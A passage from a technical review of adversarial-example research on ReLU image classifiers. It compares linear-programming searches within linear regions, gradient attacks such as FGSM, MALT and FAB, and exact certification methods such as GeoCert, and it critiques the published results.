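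In *Adversarial Example Generation*, a tutorial for the PyTorch software library, Inkawhich (2018) attacks a similar network with two convolutional layers, ReLUs and max pooling. The network correctly classifies 9,912 of the 10,000 test images before the attack. FGSM succeeds on 307 of these with a step of 0.05 and on 1,169 with a step of 0.1. The LP's 715 successes on LeNet, at a budget of 0.078, fall between these two counts.

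Another standard MNIST network, tested in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017), was even more vulnerable. Its error rate rose from 1.07% on clean images to 50.01% under FGSM with a budget of 0.1, and to 81.68% under PGD.

These networks differ, so LeNet may simply have been harder to fool. Rozsa and colleagues provide a little evidence for this, though only from one image. They attacked the LeNet that comes with Caffe, the software that Bastani and colleagues also used. They show a 9 for which three gradient methods related to FGSM needed changes of 22 to 24 grey levels, just over the budget of 20.

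The FGSM count looks odd given the LP's results. For each of the 715 images where the LP succeeded, the distance m / ‖g‖₁ to the target label is at most 20 grey levels, because it can never exceed the LP's answer. If the network stayed linear, a step of 20 along the sign of the margin's gradient would therefore always reach that label. FGSM uses the gradient of the loss, but the two directions should often be similar, because the second-highest label usually contributes most to the loss gradient. For FGSM to fail on all but one of these images, the margin would have to bend back upwards along the step almost every time, as it does in network C. That's possible but would be surprising, because FGSM succeeds much more often on similar networks.

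A programming error could also produce a count near zero. For example, a step of 0.078 applied to pixels on the scale from 0 to 255 would barely change the image. A sign error that moved the image away from the target label would leave the original label in place. Both explanations are guesses, and nothing in the study shows that either error happened.

The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the LP search beats FGSM. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness*, a later short summary of the work by Bastani, Ioannou and colleagues, omits the comparison.

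### Fine-tuning and overfitting to one attack

Bastani and colleagues also used both searches to improve LeNet. They computed adversarial examples for the training images, added them to the training set, and continued training at a lower learning rate. In the second round they again started from the original images, but attacked the newly trained network. They then measured every network with both methods:

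| LeNet version | Test accuracy | Frequency, L-BFGS | Frequency, LP | Severity, L-BFGS | Severity, LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.08% | 1.32% | 7.15% | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| L-BFGS examples, 1 round | 99.14% | 1.02% | 6.89% | 11.0 | 12.3 |
| L-BFGS examples, 2 rounds | 99.15% | 0.99% | 6.97% | 10.9 | 12.4 |
| LP examples, 1 round | 99.17% | 1.18% | 5.40% | 12.8 | 12.2 |
| LP examples, 2 rounds | 99.23% | 1.12% | 5.03% | 12.2 | 11.7 |

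Two rounds of training with L-BFGS examples reduced the frequency by a quarter as measured with L-BFGS, but by less than 3% as measured with the LP. Bastani and colleagues conclude that this network overfitted to the attack that produced its training examples. Two rounds with LP examples reduced the frequency by 30% as measured with the LP and by 15% as measured with L-BFGS, so they consider this improvement more general.

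The first conclusion has better support than the second. Two rounds of L-BFGS training reduced the number of adversarial examples the LP found only from 715 to 697, so the apparent gain almost disappears under a different attack. Training on LP examples reduced the number L-BFGS found from 132 to 112, but a difference of 20 images between single training runs could easily be chance.

The unequal score gaps are another problem. They say that a small gap improves robustness less, and they trained with a gap of 3.0 for the LP and 0.15 for L-BFGS. The LP examples may have been better training data because the network misclassified them more decisively, rather than because a linear program found them. Training with LP examples that had the smaller gap would help separate the two explanations.

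A NIPS referee also pointed out that the researchers still evaluated their network partly with their own algorithm, a practice they had criticised in others. A third attack not used to train either network would have been a better test.

On NiN, one round with LP examples reduced the frequency only from 61.5% to 59.6% and lowered the accuracy from 91.31% to 90.35%. The severity improved more, from 2.82 to 3.88 grey levels. Both averages are far below the budget of 20, so most of the examples stay within it even after a large relative increase in distance. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that NiN remains very easy to fool and believe that significant progress will require new techniques.

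Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had already found that other attacks could give similarly misleading measurements. They fine-tuned NiN on FGSM examples and measured its robustness with both FGSM and DeepFool. FGSM exaggerated the benefit of the training, and after the first extra pass through the data, DeepFool showed a loss of robustness that FGSM did not. In their main experiments, training on FGSM examples raised LeNet's test error from 1% to 4.4%, while training on DeepFool examples lowered it to 0.8%. They suspect that some of FGSM's perturbations were large enough to change which digit the image showed.

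## Whether adversarial examples lie in the starting region

The single-region LP can succeed only if some adversarial example has the same activation pattern as the original image. This is easy to check for a given example by running the network on both inputs and comparing which units are on. If the patterns differ, it is also useful to know how many regions lie between the two inputs.

### Counting the regions on a line

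In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) count the linear pieces on the straight line between two inputs. Their method, EXACTLINE, works through the network one layer at a time. Convolutions and other linear layers keep the line straight. At a ReLU layer, if a unit's input is q at the start of the line and r at the end, the unit switches on or off at the fraction −q / (r − q) of the way along, provided this lies between 0 and 1. The algorithm cuts the line at these points and passes each piece to the next layer as a separate line.

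In the two-input network from the first section, the second unit's input rises from −0.1 to 0.5 along the line from (0.2, 0.2) to the FGSM point (0.5, 0.5). The unit switches on one sixth of the way along, at (0.25, 0.25). The first unit stays on throughout, so the line has two pieces.

Analysing a line takes much less computation than analysing the space around an image. With a fixed number of ReLU layers, the number of pieces the line is divided into grows at most polynomially with the width of the layers, while the number of regions in the whole space can grow exponentially. Sotoudeh and Thakur's method often took only seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units, but it took over an hour on ImageNet-sized networks with very large max-pooling layers.

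The method also solves FGSM's problem with network B. Each margin is linear on each piece, so its lowest value on the line must occur at the end of a piece. Checking those points shows whether any step size in that direction changes the label. For network B with a budget of 1, the points are 0, 0.6 and 1, where the margins are 1, −0.2 and 0.6, so the check finds the adversarial examples that the full step misses. Sotoudeh and Thakur found a real case in a network that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions. Along one line of approach, the advice changed from "weak left" to "strong left" and back in an interval that evenly spaced samples had missed.

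### The pieces between an image and its FGSM example

Linear regions are convex, so the line segment between two inputs in the same region stays in that region. If an image and its FGSM example shared a region, EXACTLINE would return a single piece. Sotoudeh and Thakur tested this on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, using images for which the FGSM step changed the label, and found that the lines had many pieces.

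They then compared each line with one of the same size in a random direction. For both they calculated the density, meaning the number of pieces divided by the length of the line, and then took the ratio of the FGSM density to the random one. They tested networks with normal training, with PGD training, and with DiffAI, a method that trains on guaranteed bounds covering a whole set of perturbed inputs. The ratios for one of the two datasets were:

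| Training method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.99 | 1.36 | 1.76 |
| PGD | 0.97 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| DiffAI | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.38 |

On the normally trained network, the typical FGSM line was 36% denser than a random line. The excess was smaller after PGD training, and after DiffAI training the median FGSM line had none. Even with normal training, about a quarter of the FGSM lines were no denser than the random ones.

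Another experiment in the same paper allows a rough estimate of the number of pieces, which the ratios don't show. Three convolutional networks averaged about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,100 pieces on the line from an entirely black image to a CIFAR-10 test image. If every pixel of the test image were at half brightness, an FGSM step of 0.03 per pixel would be 6% as long as that line. At the same density, it would cross about 155 pieces on the first network and 840 on the last. The density near an image may be different, but this suggests that the FGSM example is usually many regions away.

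Robust training reduced the number of pieces in every direction. Networks trained with PGD, and especially with DiffAI, had up to five times fewer pieces than normally trained networks for the same change in input. Sotoudeh and Thakur leave open whether fewer pieces make a network more robust, robustness leads to fewer pieces, or something else causes both.

### How much this counts against the linear explanation

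Sotoudeh and Thakur conclude that their results falsify the fundamental assumption of the linear explanation, which they take to be that an image and its adversarial example lie in the same linear region. Goodfellow and colleagues did not need such a strict assumption. Their plot of a maxout network's scores along the FGSM direction had several straight segments rather than one, and they still considered the network too linear.

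Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledge that the assumption is stronger than necessary, because FGSM would also work if the gradient were roughly the same in every region the line crosses. They compared the gradient at the image with the gradient in each later region, weighting each region by the length of the line inside it. The average relative difference was more than 250%, which they take as further evidence against the explanation.

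A gradient can change by 250% and still point in a useful direction. In network A, the slope of the margin goes from −0.5 to −2.5 at the wall, a relative change of 400%. Half of the line from 0 to 1 lies beyond the wall, so the weighted average is 200%. FGSM still succeeds because the slope keeps its sign. A few images with very small original gradients can also dominate an average over images. The 250% figure is good evidence that the linear formula predicts the scores badly on these networks, but weaker evidence that the FGSM direction is wrong, particularly since every line in the test ended at a successful FGSM example.

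The more important limitation for the single-region LP is that the experiment followed only one line from each image. Because FGSM always takes the full step, its example can be hundreds of regions away even when another adversarial example lies in the starting region. The 2016 LP search found examples in the starting region for 7.15% of the test images on LeNet and 61.5% on NiN. Adversarial examples can therefore lie in the starting region, although the FGSM examples on the networks that Sotoudeh and Thakur tested lay outside it.

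### How close the nearest wall is

*Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) studies how the size of the regions depends on the number of units. It proves that in a network with random initial weights, the average number of regions along a line is proportional to the number of units, although a network could in theory have exponentially many. The intuition is that a unit's input doesn't usually oscillate much along a line, so it crosses the switching point only a few times and each unit adds a roughly constant number of walls.

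In fully connected networks trained on MNIST to 95–98% accuracy, the number of regions along a line stayed close to the number of units throughout training. It fell a little early on and then rose again.

The distance to the nearest wall shrinks as a network grows. Hanin and Rolnick measured an average distance of between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N from 10,000 random points, where N is the number of hidden units. Points from the training or test data gave similar results. For a network with three layers of 64 units, N is 192 and the average Euclidean distance is between about 0.002 and 0.008. The max-norm distance can't be larger than the Euclidean one, so if pixels run from 0 to 1, the nearest wall is typically within two grey levels. If the same scaling holds at 5,120 units, the size of the largest networks in the earlier LP example, the average distance would be less than a tenth of a grey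 level.

An infeasible LP proves robustness only up to the nearest boundary of the starting region. On large networks, that distance is much smaller than any perturbation budget of interest, so the proof is almost useless. Hanin and Rolnick also suggest the distance as a heuristic lower bound on the typical distance to an adversarial example, but the bound is very loose for these networks.

The LP can still succeed when a wall is close, however. Suppose a region contains every point with x₁ between −0.002 and 0.002, for any x₂, and the margin inside it is 1 − x₂. The nearest wall is only 0.002 from the origin, but an LP starting there finds an adversarial example at a distance of 1 by moving parallel to the walls. Something like this must happen on LeNet, because the LP's solutions were on average 12.4 grey levels from the original images and still inside the starting region.

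Some regions are long. The 2019 paper by Croce and colleagues that scaled up the search over many regions includes pairs of traffic-sign images that look quite different but lie in the same region. To make each pair, they moved from a training image of another class towards the target image until they reached the decision boundary, then solved for the closest point to the target within the region they had reached. Both images lie on the decision boundary, a considerable distance apart. Because these pairs are selected examples and their regions are not the starting regions of the target images, they show that a region can be large in some directions, but not how often a starting region is large enough to contain an adversarial example.

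*Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) also reports stretched regions, in a comparison of four training objectives on a two-dimensional toy dataset. The ordinary supervised classifier had the most regions, and they were the most elongated. Self-distillation, a form of training without labels, produced the largest regions on average. Two dimensions are far fewer than 784 pixels, but the result suggests that the training objective, as well as the number of units, affects how far an LP can search.

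The number of regions near the data also depends on how long the network is trained. In *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, Patel and Montúfar (2024) discuss an experiment by Humayun and colleagues in which this number dropped sharply very late in training, while the network became more robust to adversarial examples. Patel and Montúfar also report similar experiments. Hanin and Rolnick had seen the number rise again after its early fall, but they trained for only 20 passes through the data.

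To explain the late drop, Patel and Montúfar define local complexity, the average density of walls near the data. They add a little random noise to each unit's bias, which shifts its wall slightly, and calculate the expected wall area around each input. They count a unit only if a path of active units connects it to the output, which leaves out the walls that block an LP without changing the network's function. They prove that local complexity gives an upper bound on how much the network's output varies over the data, which may link fewer regions to greater robustness.

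### Training that enlarges the regions

If small regions are what limits the LP, one remedy is to train the network to have larger ones. In *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, Croce and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss for each image:

max(0, 1 − d_B/γ_B) + max(0, 1 − d_D/γ_D).

As before, d_B is the distance to the nearest wall, and d_D is the distance to the decision boundary according to the linear formula, which is negative for an image that the network misclassifies. The constants γ_B and γ_D set the distances at which the penalty stops. Pushing away one wall at a time would be slow, so in practice the penalty is averaged over several of the nearest walls, and fewer walls are included as training continues.

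They then counted the test images that pass the earlier test, with d_D no larger than d_B, and so have their nearest adversarial example in the starting region. The table shows the share of such images with normal training and with the penalty, using Euclidean distance:

| Images | One hidden layer | Ten hidden layers | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.02% → 0.20% | 0.02% → 0.06% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
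| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.37% → 11.22% | 0.04% → 9.90% | 0.00% → 0.09% |
| German traffic signs | 1.12% → 99.97% | 0.14% → 94.86% | 0.00% → 0.00% |

With normal training, the share never exceeds about 1%. The penalty raises it to nearly 100% on traffic signs for fully connected networks, but has almost no effect on convolutional networks or on MNIST.

The low percentages in the table are a minimum for how often the nearest adversarial example lies in the starting region. The test requires the decision boundary to be closer than every wall, including walls in directions the LP never needs to take. Network C fails the test for this reason, yet the LP finds its nearest adversarial example. The LP can also succeed with an example that isn't the nearest, as long as it is within the budget, so it may succeed on more images than the percentages indicate.

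When the test succeeds, it gives the exact minimum distortion, which can be used to check gradient attacks. On the traffic-sign network with one hidden layer, Croce and colleagues ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on 12,596 images whose minimum distortion they knew. The attack's perturbations were at least 10% longer than the minimum for 2,330 images and at least 20% longer for 1,145, and the worst was 235% longer. The attack took 16,327 seconds, while their calculation took 1,701.

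Larger regions did not consistently make the networks harder to attack. Croce and colleagues compared networks trained with both parts of the penalty to networks trained with only the d_D part. On MNIST with one hidden layer, including the wall distance raised the average distance they could prove safe from 0.35 to 0.69, but the average distance at which the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded was 1.69 for both networks. On Fashion-MNIST the attack distance fell from 1.30 to 0.85, and on traffic signs it rose from 0.63 to 0.69. So the main benefit was that robustness became easier to prove. A linear classifier has a single region that covers the whole input space, yet Goodfellow and colleagues' linear classifier for 3s and 7s was easy to attack.

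### Why gradients can work across many regions

Gradient attacks often succeed many regions away from the image, even though the gradient they use is exact only in the region where they compute it. This can happen if the gradient changes little at each wall. For example, suppose the margin is 1 − x + 0.01 relu(x − 0.1) and the search starts from x = 0. The wall at 0.1 changes the slope only from −1 to −0.99, so FGSM with a budget of 1.1 crosses it and reaches a margin of −0.09. The single-region LP excludes points beyond the wall however little the slope changes, and it is infeasible because the margin is at least 0.9 throughout the starting region.

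In a wide network, a single unit contributes only a small part of the gradient. Suppose a network has one hidden layer with 5,000 units on, and each contributes a gradient vector of the same length in a random direction. In a space with many dimensions, these vectors are nearly perpendicular, so their sum is about √5,000 times as long as one vector. If a step crosses 100 walls and so switches 100 units, the gradient changes by about √100 times the length of one vector. The relative change is about √(100/5,000), or 14%. Trained networks are not random, but measurements on them suggest something similar. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (Plate, Ganzer and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Gamba and colleagues, which found that many regions of trained networks have similar linear functions.

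Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, distinguish three scales of distance from an image. At the microscopic scale no unit switches, so the network is exactly linear. At the macroscopic scale it is highly non-linear. The mesoscopic scale lies between them and is the typical distance to the nearest adversarial example. They argue that networks are almost linear at this scale. A single-region LP is limited to the microscopic scale, at least in directions where the region's boundary is close.

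To test their claim, they moved away from each test image in 100 equal steps and measured the change in the gradient, divided by the length of the original gradient. They used two adversarially trained networks, with budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet. In random directions the change was very small. In the direction of the gradient, which is the one that matters for an attack, each step also changed the gradient very little, but the changes added up to a larger total. In the cases they plot, the networks' scores still stayed close to the linear prediction along paths to adversarial examples.

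These results seem to conflict with the average change of more than 250% that Sotoudeh and Thakur found. Part of the difference may come from training, because Melamed and colleagues tested only networks trained to be robust. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that such networks have fewer pieces. The newer networks are also much larger. The evidence for near-linearity is therefore stronger for adversarially trained networks than for normally trained ones.

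The theoretical support is also limited. Melamed and colleagues define near-linearity as a relative gradient change that tends to zero as the number of input dimensions grows. The change they measured was about the same for CIFAR-100, with 3,072 input values, as for ImageNet, with 150,528. They consider this encouraging because the change did not grow, but their definition requires it to shrink. They also prove near-linearity for trained networks with one hidden layer when the data lie in a low-dimensional subspace and the step is perpendicular to it. The proof requires a smooth activation function whose slope is always positive, which excludes the ReLU.

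Their attack, MALT, is a more practical test of the idea. AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, aims its targeted attacks at the nine wrong labels with the highest scores. MALT considers 100 labels and divides each one's margin by the length of that margin's gradient, calculated once at the original image. For a linear network, this gives the Euclidean distance to the boundary with that label. MALT then runs APGD, a version of PGD that needs no manual tuning, on the nine labels with the smallest results.

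On nine robust networks, MALT succeeded on every image that AutoAttack did. It was about five times faster on ImageNet and three and a half times faster on CIFAR-100. It also found a few extra examples, but the largest gain on ImageNet was 0.06 percentage points, or three images out of 5,000. One successful target label ranked only 52nd by score, and more successful attacks targeted MALT's first choice than the label with the highest score. The linear formula therefore helps choose target labels whose examples may lie many regions away, but APGD still has to recompute the gradient at every step to reach those examples.

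The network looked less linear than usual on the path to that 52nd-ranked label, and AutoAttack had failed on that image. Melamed and colleagues conjecture that images are harder to attack when the network is less linear around them. If so, gradients are least reliable for the images on which gradient attacks fail, and a network being close to linear on average is little reason to treat those failures as evidence of robustness.

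## Searching many linear regions, at random or in order of distance

The single-region LP can search the region containing any point y, not only the one containing the original image x. The sign constraints then come from y's activation pattern and keep the solution in that region, while the objective still measures the distance from x. If the LP is infeasible, the search moves to another region. Solving it in every region would give the network's minimum distortion, but there are far too many regions, so a practical method needs a way to choose among them.

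Distances in this section are Euclidean, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, unless the text says otherwise. Using Euclidean distance makes the program for one region quadratic instead of linear.

### How the 2018 attack chooses regions

Croce and Hein explain why it doesn't work to solve the program in one region, step into the region next to the solution, and follow the decision boundary from there. The solution usually lies where several walls meet, and the number of regions that touch that point grows exponentially with the number of walls. If ten walls meet there, up to 1,024 regions touch that point. Even if a search could check them all, they might contain only worse examples.

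Their 2018 attack samples regions at random instead:

1. Run DeepFool to get a first adversarial example, then use binary search on the line between x and that example to find a closer point on the decision boundary.
2. Solve the program in x's own region, and keep the answer if it is closer to x.
3. Keep a list of ten adversarial examples, which at first are ten copies of the best one. Sample ten random points around each and solve the program in the region of every sampled point. An answer replaces the worst example on the list if it is closer to x than that example and less than 1.5 times as far away as the best one. Do all this five times.
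4. Sample ten more points around the best example alone and solve the program in their regions.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 twice more, sampling closer to the examples each time.

Each round samples 5 × 10 × 10 + 10 = 510 points. Three rounds plus the starting region give at most 1,531 regions, because the attack skips any region it has already checked.

Random points fall more often in large regions, which Croce and Hein consider an advantage because each linear program then covers more of the input space. They draw each sample's distance from the example uniformly, so that some samples land close to it. Sampling uniformly by volume would put practically every point near the edge of the ball, where almost all the volume of a 784-dimensional ball lies.

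The two-input version of network A, with margin 1 − 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 2 relu(x₁ − 0.5), is small enough to work through by hand. From the origin, DeepFool steps to (1, 1), where the margin is −1 and the distance is 1.41. Binary search along that line shortens the step to (0.67, 0.67), at a distance of 0.94. The linear program in the starting region gives (0.5, 1.5), which is farther away, so the attack discards it. Once a random sample has x₁ above 0.5, the attack solves the program in the second region and gets (0.77, 0.15), at a distance of 0.78. This is the minimum distortion, since the attack has now searched both regions.

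### What the 2018 results measure

Croce and Hein first tested the region search on two MNIST networks with 50 and 65 hidden units, which are small enough for an exact solver based on mixed-integer programming. On both networks, the region search found the optimum for all 50 test images. The Carlini-Wagner attack's perturbations were on average 3% longer than the optimum on one network and 7% longer on the other, and about 45% longer on the worst image for each network. The region search took about 2 seconds per image on the first network and less than half a second on the second. The exact solver took more than 1,000 seconds, although Croce and Hein warn that their implementation of it may be slow. The region search cannot verify that its results are optimal, so the exact solver was needed to confirm this.

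Croce and Hein then attacked 18 larger networks with one, five or ten hidden layers of 1,024 units. The networks classified MNIST digits, traffic signs or CIFAR-10 photographs, and half had adversarial training. For each image, they divided the length of the Carlini-Wagner perturbation by the length of their own, so a ratio above 1 means theirs was shorter. The average ratio was between 1.013 and 1.090 on 16 of the networks. On the other two, the ten-layer MNIST networks, it was 0.989 and 0.997. The second of these had adversarial training, and its average excludes 61 of the 500 images because Carlini-Wagner found no adversarial example for them.

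Most of the region search's advantage on the 61 failures comes from DeepFool. On the same network, DeepFool failed for only 4 of the 500 images, so for at least 57 of the 61, the region search started from an adversarial example that DeepFool had already found. When DeepFool fails, the attack searches the line from x to an all-black image, which works if the network labels the black image differently from x.

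The attack returned an adversarial example for every image on all 18 networks, but it started with an example from another method before solving any linear programs. It also sets no limit on the example's distance from the image, so even a distant example counts as a success. These results therefore measure how much closer the search can bring an existing example, not how often a search through regions would find a first one, as the 2016 LP search had to do.

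By that measure the attack is good on average but poor on some images. On one image from the same ten-layer network, the Carlini-Wagner perturbation was 27% as long as the one from the region search. On an adversarially trained MNIST network with one hidden layer, Carlini-Wagner was more than 5% better on 79 of 1,000 images. Croce and Hein ran their attack repeatedly on these 79 images, starting each run from the previous result. The average ratio of Carlini-Wagner's perturbation length to the region search's was 0.51 at the starting points, 0.87 after the first run and 0.93 after the seventh. By then the region search had found shorter perturbations than Carlini-Wagner on 24 of the images. The result for one image still improved by 45.7% in the fifth run, so 1,531 regions were too few for some images.

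### Scaling the search to convolutional networks

The 2018 attack stores a matrix with a row for every hidden unit and a column for every pixel. In 2019 Croce and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network with 2.88 million units, for which that matrix would have nearly nine billion entries. Their new solver only needs to multiply the matrix or its transpose by a vector, and it does this without building the matrix, by passing the vector forwards or backwards through the network. The whole attack can then run on a graphics processor, as long as the network fits in memory. The new solver was roughly 1,000 times faster than the old one, which used a commercial package on an ordinary processor.

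The solver works on the dual, a companion problem in which every feasible point gives a lower bound on the smallest distance in the region. Once this bound exceeds the distance of the best example so far, the region can't contain a closer one, so the solver stops. Otherwise it stops after 500 steps with an approximate answer. The attack runs the network on this answer to check that the label changes. If it doesn't, the attack tries points slightly farther out on the same line, provided they would still be closer than the best example.

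Croce and colleagues call the attack gradient-free because it doesn't follow the gradient of the loss from one region to the next, so it needs no step size for moving through the image space. Within a region, though, the solver takes gradient steps on the dual problem.

The 2019 version also replaces DeepFool as the source of starting points. It ranks the wrong labels by their scores at x. For each of the top few labels, it takes the nearest training image that the network correctly gives that label, then uses binary search between that image and x to find a point on the decision boundary. On MNIST, the attack used five such starts and tried up to 500 regions from each. It samples only around the current best example and favours the side facing x. This version also always returns an adversarial example, because a training image with another label is already a valid, if distant, starting point.

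### The robustness figures that the search lowered

Croce and colleagues compared the attacks by accuracy at a given budget, which is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the attack finds no adversarial example within that budget. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

The differences were largest on one MNIST network, which Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist PGD in the max norm. The table gives its accuracy on 500 test images. The last column shows Croce and Hein's results on the same network with FAB, the adaptive boundary attack mentioned earlier.

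| Euclidean budget | PGD, 10,000 restarts | Carlini-Wagner | Region search | FAB, 100 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 87.8% | 88.8% | 73.6% | 65.4% |
| 1.5 | 74.8% | 77.6% | 25.8% | 12.2% |
| 2.0 | 53.6% | 64.4% | 3.2% | 0.2% |
| 2.5 | 24.8% | 53.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

At a budget of 2.0, the network appears fairly robust when tested with PGD and Carlini-Wagner, but the region search finds an adversarial example for nearly every image. At a budget of 1.5, the previous best figure was 35%, which Schott and colleagues reached by taking the best result of eleven attacks for each image. The region search alone lowered it to 25.8%.

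These figures measure robustness in Euclidean distance, but the network was trained for robustness in the max norm. At a max-norm budget of 0.3, none of the attacks that Croce and Hein tried brought its accuracy below 87.2%. The region search did not test this max-norm robustness, but it showed that the robustness does not carry over to Euclidean distance.

PGD also overestimated the robustness of networks trained for provable robustness. One MNIST network was trained with both adversarial training and the penalty that pushes away the walls and the decision boundary. At a Euclidean budget of 2.0, its accuracy was 27.0% under PGD with 10,000 restarts and 4.8% under the region search. These results don't contradict any proof, because the training aimed at guarantees for max-norm changes of up to 0.1.

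The advantage was smaller elsewhere. On traffic signs, the region search gave the lowest accuracy, or tied for it, in all 15 comparisons, but it led by at most 4.2 percentage points. On three CIFAR-10 networks, Carlini-Wagner was slightly better on average, and the region search was never more than 1.4 points behind the best attack. On the network with 2.88 million units, the region search and PGD with 1,000 restarts stayed within 3 points of each other on 100 images.

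Croce and colleagues emphasise the worst cases. In their main tests, the region search was never more than 5 points behind the best attack, while every other attack fell at least 50 points behind at least once, always on the MNIST network in the table. Large failures on one network are a good reason to add a different kind of attack to an evaluation, but they don't show that gradient attacks often fail this badly.

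The search was also slow. Attacking 500 CIFAR-10 images took 150 hours on one graphics processor, or 18 minutes per image. Carlini-Wagner with 100,000 iterations took 55 hours. PGD with 10,000 restarts took 18 hours for each budget, and DeepFool took less than a minute.

### A gradient attack lowers the figures again

Like DeepFool, FAB repeatedly moves to the linearised decision boundary, but it chooses a point biased towards the original image. When the label changes, it moves a tenth of the way back towards the original and continues from there. It has no sign constraints, so it can cross from one linear region to another.

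With 100 restarts, FAB reduced the accuracy of the MNIST network at a budget of 1.5 from 25.8% to 12.2%, while a single run left it at 47.0%. Croce and Hein attribute PGD's poor results on this network to gradient masking, in which standard gradient attacks struggle to find adversarial examples that do exist. FAB uses the gradients of score differences instead of the loss, and it did better than the region search, so gradients were still useful for attacking this network.

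The two results also show that when the region search finds nothing within a budget, this can be weak evidence that no adversarial example exists. At 1.5, the search found no adversarial example for 129 of the 500 images, and FAB found none for 61. At least 68 of the 129 therefore had an example that the search missed, even though it tried up to 2,500 regions for each image.

Averages over several networks make the region search look less exceptional. Croce and Hein tested three MNIST and three CIFAR-10 networks at five Euclidean budgets each. This table shows the average accuracy with and without the MNIST network discussed above:

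| Attack | All six networks | Without that network |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 45.1% | 40.9% |
| PGD, 100 restarts | 44.9% | 43.0% |
| Region search | 37.0% | 40.3% |
| FAB, 100 restarts | 35.6% | 39.6% |

Without that one network, the region search's lead over Carlini-Wagner falls from about 8 points to less than 1. Croce and Hein left the region search out of their tests on a subset of ImageNet because it hardly scales to models of that size.

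### GeoCert: crossing the nearest wall first

A random search has no natural end, because the next region might always contain a closer example. Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019), in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, solve this by searching regions in order of distance from the image. Their algorithm, GeoCert, keeps a list of walls sorted by their distance from x. The list begins with the walls of the starting region and any pieces of the decision boundary inside it. GeoCert repeatedly takes the nearest item off the list:

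- If the item is a wall, GeoCert crosses it and adds the walls and boundary pieces of the region on the other side, unless it has already visited that region.
- If the item is a piece of the decision boundary, GeoCert stops. The distance to that piece is the minimum distortion.

This is exact because, if a closer adversarial example existed, GeoCert would have taken a closer item from the list first. If the example were in a visited region, the list would contain a closer piece of the decision boundary. If it were in an unvisited region, the straight line from x to the example would leave the visited regions through a wall still on the list, and that wall would be closer to x than the example is. The argument relies on neighbouring regions fitting together along whole walls, which Jordan and colleagues prove for piecewise-linear networks. Apart from exceptional choices of weights, exactly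 one unit switches at each wall, so GeoCert can determine the activation pattern on the other side.

On network C, GeoCert proves that the single-region LP's answer in the max norm is the minimum distortion, which the LP alone could not prove. The two nearest items on the first list are the wall at 0.3 and the boundary piece at 1.4, which is the LP's answer. GeoCert crosses the wall and finds that the nearest boundary piece in the second region is also at 1.4. The next item it takes is therefore a piece of the decision boundary, which proves that the minimum distortion is 1.4.

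On network A, the LP is infeasible in the starting region. GeoCert crosses the wall at 0.5 and finds the decision boundary at 0.8.

### What the guarantee costs

GeoCert solves a linear or quadratic program to find the distance to each wall, and a region can have as many walls as the network has hidden units. When it orders regions by distance alone, GeoCert must also visit every region closer to x than the nearest adversarial example, and the number of regions is exponential in the worst case.

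Jordan and colleagues use two main shortcuts. The first needs a known adversarial example, which a quick PGD attack can supply. GeoCert can then ignore any wall farther away than that example. It can often rule out a wall without solving a program, because the distance to the infinite plane containing the wall has a simple formula, and if the plane is too far away, the wall is too.

The second shortcut changes the order of the list. If the margin can't fall by more than L per unit of distance, a point with margin m is at least m/L away from the decision boundary. Adding m/L to each wall's distance postpones walls where the margin is still large. Jordan and colleagues prove that the final answer remains exact. On a 40-unit network that classifies all ten digits, the shortcut reduced the average number of regions visited from 90 to 28. On a 70-unit network that only distinguishes 1s from 7s,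 it reduced the average from about 5 to 4.

These counts are far below the worst case, but the networks are tiny. On two networks that classify 1s and 7s, GeoCert averaged between 1.3 and 22 seconds per image, depending on the network and the norm. A mixed-integer solver took between 0.7 and 5.8 seconds. Jordan and colleagues acknowledge that such solvers are typically faster at finding exact answers.

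A figure in the GeoCert paper compares GeoCert's nearest adversarial examples for several digits with those of the Carlini-Wagner attack. GeoCert's perturbations were on average 31.6% shorter. This gap is much larger than the one Croce and Hein found on their two small networks, so the quality of the Carlini-Wagner examples seems to depend heavily on the network and the images.

Fromherz, Fredrikson and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification*, timed GeoCert on slightly larger MNIST networks. They allowed 120 seconds per image to decide whether an adversarial example existed within a Euclidean budget of 0.25. The table shows how many of 100 images ran out of time with GeoCert and with their own method:

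| Hidden layers × units per layer | GeoCert | Fast geometric projections |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 20 | 9 | 1 |
| 6 × 20 | 42 | 7 |
| 9 × 20 | 80 | 37 |
| 3 × 40 | 73 | 37 |

The largest of these networks has only 180 hidden units. The mixed-integer solver did worse than GeoCert on them. It ran out of time on 33 images for the smallest network and on all 100 for each of the others. The ranking of the two exact methods therefore depends on the networks and the settings.

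Fast geometric projections save time by solving no programs. For each wall, the method measures only the distance to the infinite plane that contains it, and visits the region beyond if that plane is within the budget. This may add unnecessary regions, but it can't miss a region within the budget. When the method finds a possible decision boundary within the budget, it computes the nearest point on the boundary's plane and runs the network there. If the label changes, that point is an adversarial example. If not, the point lies outside the region, and the method can't determine whether some other part of the boundary lies both inside the region and within the budget. It then continues through the remaining regions, and if it finds no definite example, it returns "unknown". On the four networks in the table, it returned "unknown" for 3 to 5 of the 100 images.

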